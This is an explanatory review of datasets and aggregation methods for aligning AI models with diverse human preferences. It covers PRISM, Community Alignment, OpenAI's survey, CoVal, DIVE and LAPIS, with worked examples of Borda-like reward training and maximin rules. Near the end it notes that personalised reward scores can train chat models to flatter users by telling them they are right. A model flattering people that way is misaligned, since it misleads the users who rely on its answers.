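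The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, and the researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as secular to traditional or self-expression to security. People's choices centred on the middle answers but varied widely within every country. Nearly all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and by the researchers' measure they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

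The 41% is less certain than the lean. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each person saw only about seven per scale. If people chose at random among the three selected answers, their scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance explains some of the variety. The main analysis also excludes every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so it misses some of people's support for what models already say.

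When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then trained Llama models towards each set of values, using PRISM's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge. With ordinary candidate answers, even the original ones from PRISM's 21 models, the fine-tuned versions beat the untrained model about as often as chance. With the more varied answers, they won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The experiment shows that varied candidates make these values easier to learn, but because GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, it doesn't show that people who hold these values would like the answers.

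The researchers used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English, and 44% include the person's explanation of their choice. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, several times PRISM's rate.

### OpenAI asks the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries that tested the company's Model Spec against public opinion. Participants ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts on contested subjects. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

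That 80% is hard to interpret. OpenAI chose the prompts and acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. The model might therefore have agreed with the participants whatever the Model Spec said. Running it without the document, or with some rules reversed, would show how much the document contributed.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI argues that participants judged single answers and couldn't weigh wider risks, such as political manipulation on a mass scale. This is a good reason not to treat the survey as a binding vote. OpenAI also says it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and its argument is a weaker reason for that omission.

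The same participants also rated written criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides the results in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another is to include Islamic context. The shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt and includes neither of these.

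Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often favours the dominant views among participants. The full version favours the criteria prepared in advance, though this is less obvious. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people gets twice the weight of one rated only by its author. Participants never saw one another's additions, so they could not rate them.

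In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons with either version. Dropping the conflicting criteria may still have lost something, because a score can predict most people's choices without reflecting what a minority wants.

### Harm and taste in pictures

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built the DIVE dataset from ratings of how harmful 1,000 generated pictures were. They deliberately favoured pictures whose safety earlier judges had disagreed about. The 637 raters in the main analysis were spread almost evenly across 30 groups defined by gender, generation and ethnicity.

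When raters scored how harmful they personally found the pictures, women had a 55% probability of giving a higher score than men, where 50% would mean no difference. The probability was 57% for Black raters compared with White raters, and 50.3% for Generation Z compared with Generation X. A person's group is therefore a weak predictor of how that person will rate a picture.

A rater's demographic group mattered more for particular pictures. In simulations with five raters at a time, South Asian, Latino and Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 of the 450 pictures for bias when everyone else would have passed them. Two automatic classifiers and raters trained in safety policy also missed many biased pictures that the diverse raters considered harmful. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they can't tell whether those raters missed the pictures because of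 the policy or because of who they are.

LAPIS, the collection of artworks that Guo and colleagues ran through reward models, measures taste. Maerten, Chen and colleagues (*LAPIS*, 2025) chose its 11,723 works with art historians and recorded personal details about each rater. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports that there were 555 raters, that each work received 24 scores, and that individual differences and noise account for 62% of the variation in those scores.

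To check whether this disagreement was lasting, the researchers split the artworks into halves and measured how much each rater preferred abstract to figurative art in each half. The two measurements correlated at 0.96, so this preference is stable. Slocum and colleagues had asked whether a dissenting 40% represents real preferences or mistakes, and for abstract art the disagreement largely reflects real preferences. But such a broad preference is easy to measure when the typical rater scores 479 works, and the result doesn't show that the whole 62% is equally stable.

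### Use in training

None of the papers that introduced these datasets reports a released chatbot or image generator trained on them.

| Dataset | Participants | What they judged | Known use in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 1,500 | answers by 21 language models | Llama experiments, with new labels |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | four answers per prompt | none reported with its release |
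| collective alignment | about 1,000 | four answers per prompt | indirect, through the Model Spec |
| DIVE | 637 | harm in 1,000 pictures | suggested as future work |
| LAPIS | 555 | 11,723 artworks | research models that predict ratings |

OpenAI's survey is the most clearly able to influence a product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a change to its wording can affect released models even if OpenAI never trains on the survey's rankings. LAPIS has helped to train systems that judge art. For example, *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026) uses it to teach an aesthetic predictor concepts such as style and genre. All five datasets are public, so companies may also have used them without saying so.

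### Why more raters don't settle the matter

If 60% of people prefer one picture and 40% prefer another, asking 10,000 more will measure the split more precisely, but somebody still has to decide how the generator should handle it. Bradley–Terry training builds in part of that decision. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that if raters compare all pairs equally often, this training ranks options in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by adding up the shares of people who prefer it to each rival.

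The reason lies in how training fits the scores. It stops when no small change to an option's score would improve the fit, and for option A this happens when

sum over rivals of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(rival))) = sum over rivals of the share who prefer A

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A, and the right side is A's Borda count. Raising r(A) increases the left side, so options with higher counts get higher scores.

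Suppose people rank three pictures made for the same prompt. A is a watercolour, B is a photograph, and C is a slightly worse photograph. If 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the shares add up as follows.

| Picture | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, watercolour | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B, photograph | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
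| C, worse photograph | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

60% of people prefer the watercolour to the good photograph, but the watercolour loses the count by 1.2 to 1.4. The fitted scores put the photograph about 0.31 above the watercolour, which wrongly implies that 58% of people prefer the photograph.

Training makes the reversal larger. Suppose the penalty weight β is 0.1 and the generator starts out equally likely to make each photograph. If it is trained on comparisons of A and B alone, it ends up making A 98% of the time. If C is included, it makes B 95% of the time and almost never makes C. People's tastes are the same in both cases, so the winner depends on whether someone adds C, the worse photograph, to the comparison.

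This could easily happen by accident. A generator that mostly makes photographs will give raters many inferior ones for the best photograph to beat. The result also depends on how often raters make each comparison. In this example, A keeps the lead if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare C with each of the other two.

The count's result is defensible because someone looking for a compromise might prefer B, which is nobody's last choice, to A, which comes last for 40% of people. Majority rule would pick A here, but in other cases it can produce no winner. If three equal groups rank the pictures A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Collecting more votes won't settle which of these drawbacks a developer should accept.

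### Scores for groups

A developer could instead train a separate score for each group, so that people who like watercolours get them. This works only if people in the same group have similar tastes. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, preferences varied widely within every country, so a single French or Indian score would also leave many people out. Differences between demographic groups in DIVE were also small.

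Rastogi and colleagues respond that narrower groups fit better. They divided each group's agreement with itself by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters from Generation Z scored 1.39, compared with 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole. But after the researchers corrected for the number of groups tested, only two of the 31 combined groups in their published results stood out clearly, and both consisted of younger Black raters. The researchers treat demographics as a rough substitute for experience and suggest trying people's values or self-descriptions. PRISM already includes such descriptions.

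Simulating groups of raters with AI would save money, but the simulations aren't ready to replace people. A small Google model's harm scores had an average correlation of 0.02 with people's scores when the prompt included no demographic information, and 0.23 when it specified which group to represent. The researchers didn't report testing the model with the wrong group as a control, so the extra instructions may have raised the correlation without making the scores better reflect that group's views.

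### Protecting the worst-off group

Under a maximin rule, the developer chooses the output whose lowest group average rating is highest. This protects a minority from outputs it strongly dislikes, but the choice depends on how someone divides people into groups. The table gives hypothetical ratings out of 10.

| Group | Share of people | Watercolour | Photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| majority | 60% | 10 | 5 |
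| minority | 40% | 2 | 6 |
| minority, larger part | 35% | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| minority, smaller part | 5% | 3 | 1 |

The watercolour has the higher overall average, 6.8 against 5.4. With two groups, maximin selects the photograph, because its lowest group rating is 5 and the watercolour's is 2. If the two parts of the minority count as separate groups, the photograph's lowest rating falls to 1 and maximin selects the watercolour.

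Small samples are another problem, because DIVE has about 32 ratings for each picture, or roughly one for each of its 30 groups. The "worst-off group" for a single picture could therefore be whichever group the strictest rater belongs to. Averaging over many pictures would help, but the rule would then protect groups only on average and not from any particular picture.

The 637 raters in DIVE's main analysis earned $22.50 each, about $14,000 in total. Equal coverage of 100,000 pictures would cost around $1.4 million. Developers can save money by using many raters for only some of the data. Community Alignment, for example, has judgments from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts, but not for all its comparisons.

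People also use rating scales differently. A group that rarely gives scores above 6 will look badly served under maximin even if its members are satisfied. Subtracting each rater's average would correct for strict raters, but it would also hide the dissatisfaction of people who dislike nearly everything the generator makes.

### A distribution instead of an average

A reward model can also predict the full distribution of reactions to an output. Unlike an average or HPSv3's single-peaked estimate of uncertainty, this would distinguish a picture that everyone rates 6 from one that half of raters rate 9 and half rate 3.

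Developers could then choose a scoring rule to suit the purpose. If they score each picture by its tenth percentile, roughly the reaction of its harshest critics, the safe picture gets 6 and the divisive one gets 3. At the ninetieth percentile, the safe picture still gets 6, but the divisive one gets 9. The tenth percentile makes sense when a picture might hurt people, but for art a developer might prefer the ninetieth, which favors work that some people love.

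Estimating the range takes many raters per output. If 60% of a population prefers one answer and 40% prefers the other, a sample of ten people will favour the less popular answer 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Even the Community Alignment prompts that have ten raters therefore give only a rough idea of how divided people are about a single pair of answers.

### Personal scores

Scoring pictures separately for each person avoids combining different people's tastes. Midjourney, an image company whose users supplied some of HPSv3's votes, lets each user build a profile by choosing between pictures, then adjusts its generator to suit that user.

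A new user has made few choices, so some methods also use information from other people. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one called PAL, which learns several typical tastes and treats each person as a mixture of them. This can work quickly when the tastes are far apart. For example, if every user were equally likely to be Krea's fashion-photography fan or its drawing fan, a single choice between a photograph and a drawing would identify which one they were with 98% confidence, using the earlier scores. But someone whose taste isn't a mixture of the typical ones would still get a poor score, no matter how many choices they made.

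Users can also state what they want. Jin and colleagues trained a reward model that takes a written criterion along with the prompt and the output. In one example, the prompt is for a man and a woman made of clay. One of two pictures wins if the criterion is that the couple should seem connected, but the pictures tie if the criterion is that the material should clearly be clay.

The method worked much better for text than for pictures. Without the 69,000 training examples that included criteria, the model's accuracy on written answers fell from 75% to 55%, but its accuracy on pictures rose from 58.4% to 59.1%. HPSv2, which was built to predict general preference, reached 63.9% on the same pictures. The model may therefore have learned little about applying visual criteria. A stricter test would give it opposite criteria for the same two pictures and check whether it reversed its choice.

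Three doctoral students in computer science wrote the test criteria and decided which choices counted as correct, and the researchers discarded examples on which the students disagreed. GPT-4o wrote the training criteria. A user who types their own criterion has more control, which is consistent with the argument for following explicit requests, but how the model interprets that criterion still depends on these earlier choices.

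Training on a personal score can reduce variety, as training on a pooled score does. Someone who picks photographs over watercolours 70% of the time still wants a watercolour now and then. But if β is 0.1 and the generator starts out making both equally often, training would lead it to make photographs 99.98% of the time.

In chat, the greater danger is flattery. A score based on one person's votes can end up rewarding answers that tell them they are right, with no other voters to outweigh that preference. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may also want things that harm them or others. One answer is to personalise tone and style while a shared score covers accuracy and safety. OpenAI takes a similar position, offering custom personalities within limits that it sets. The boundary between tone and accuracy isn't always clear, because a warm tone can make a bad idea sound better than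 it is.

With any of these methods, the developer still chooses the groups, the percentile or the limits on personal scores. Publishing the individual ratings lets other people try a different rule and see what changes. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a disputed criterion and checking whether the ranking of models stays the same. Outsiders can do this with CoVal today, but only the company can change the rule behind its released model.
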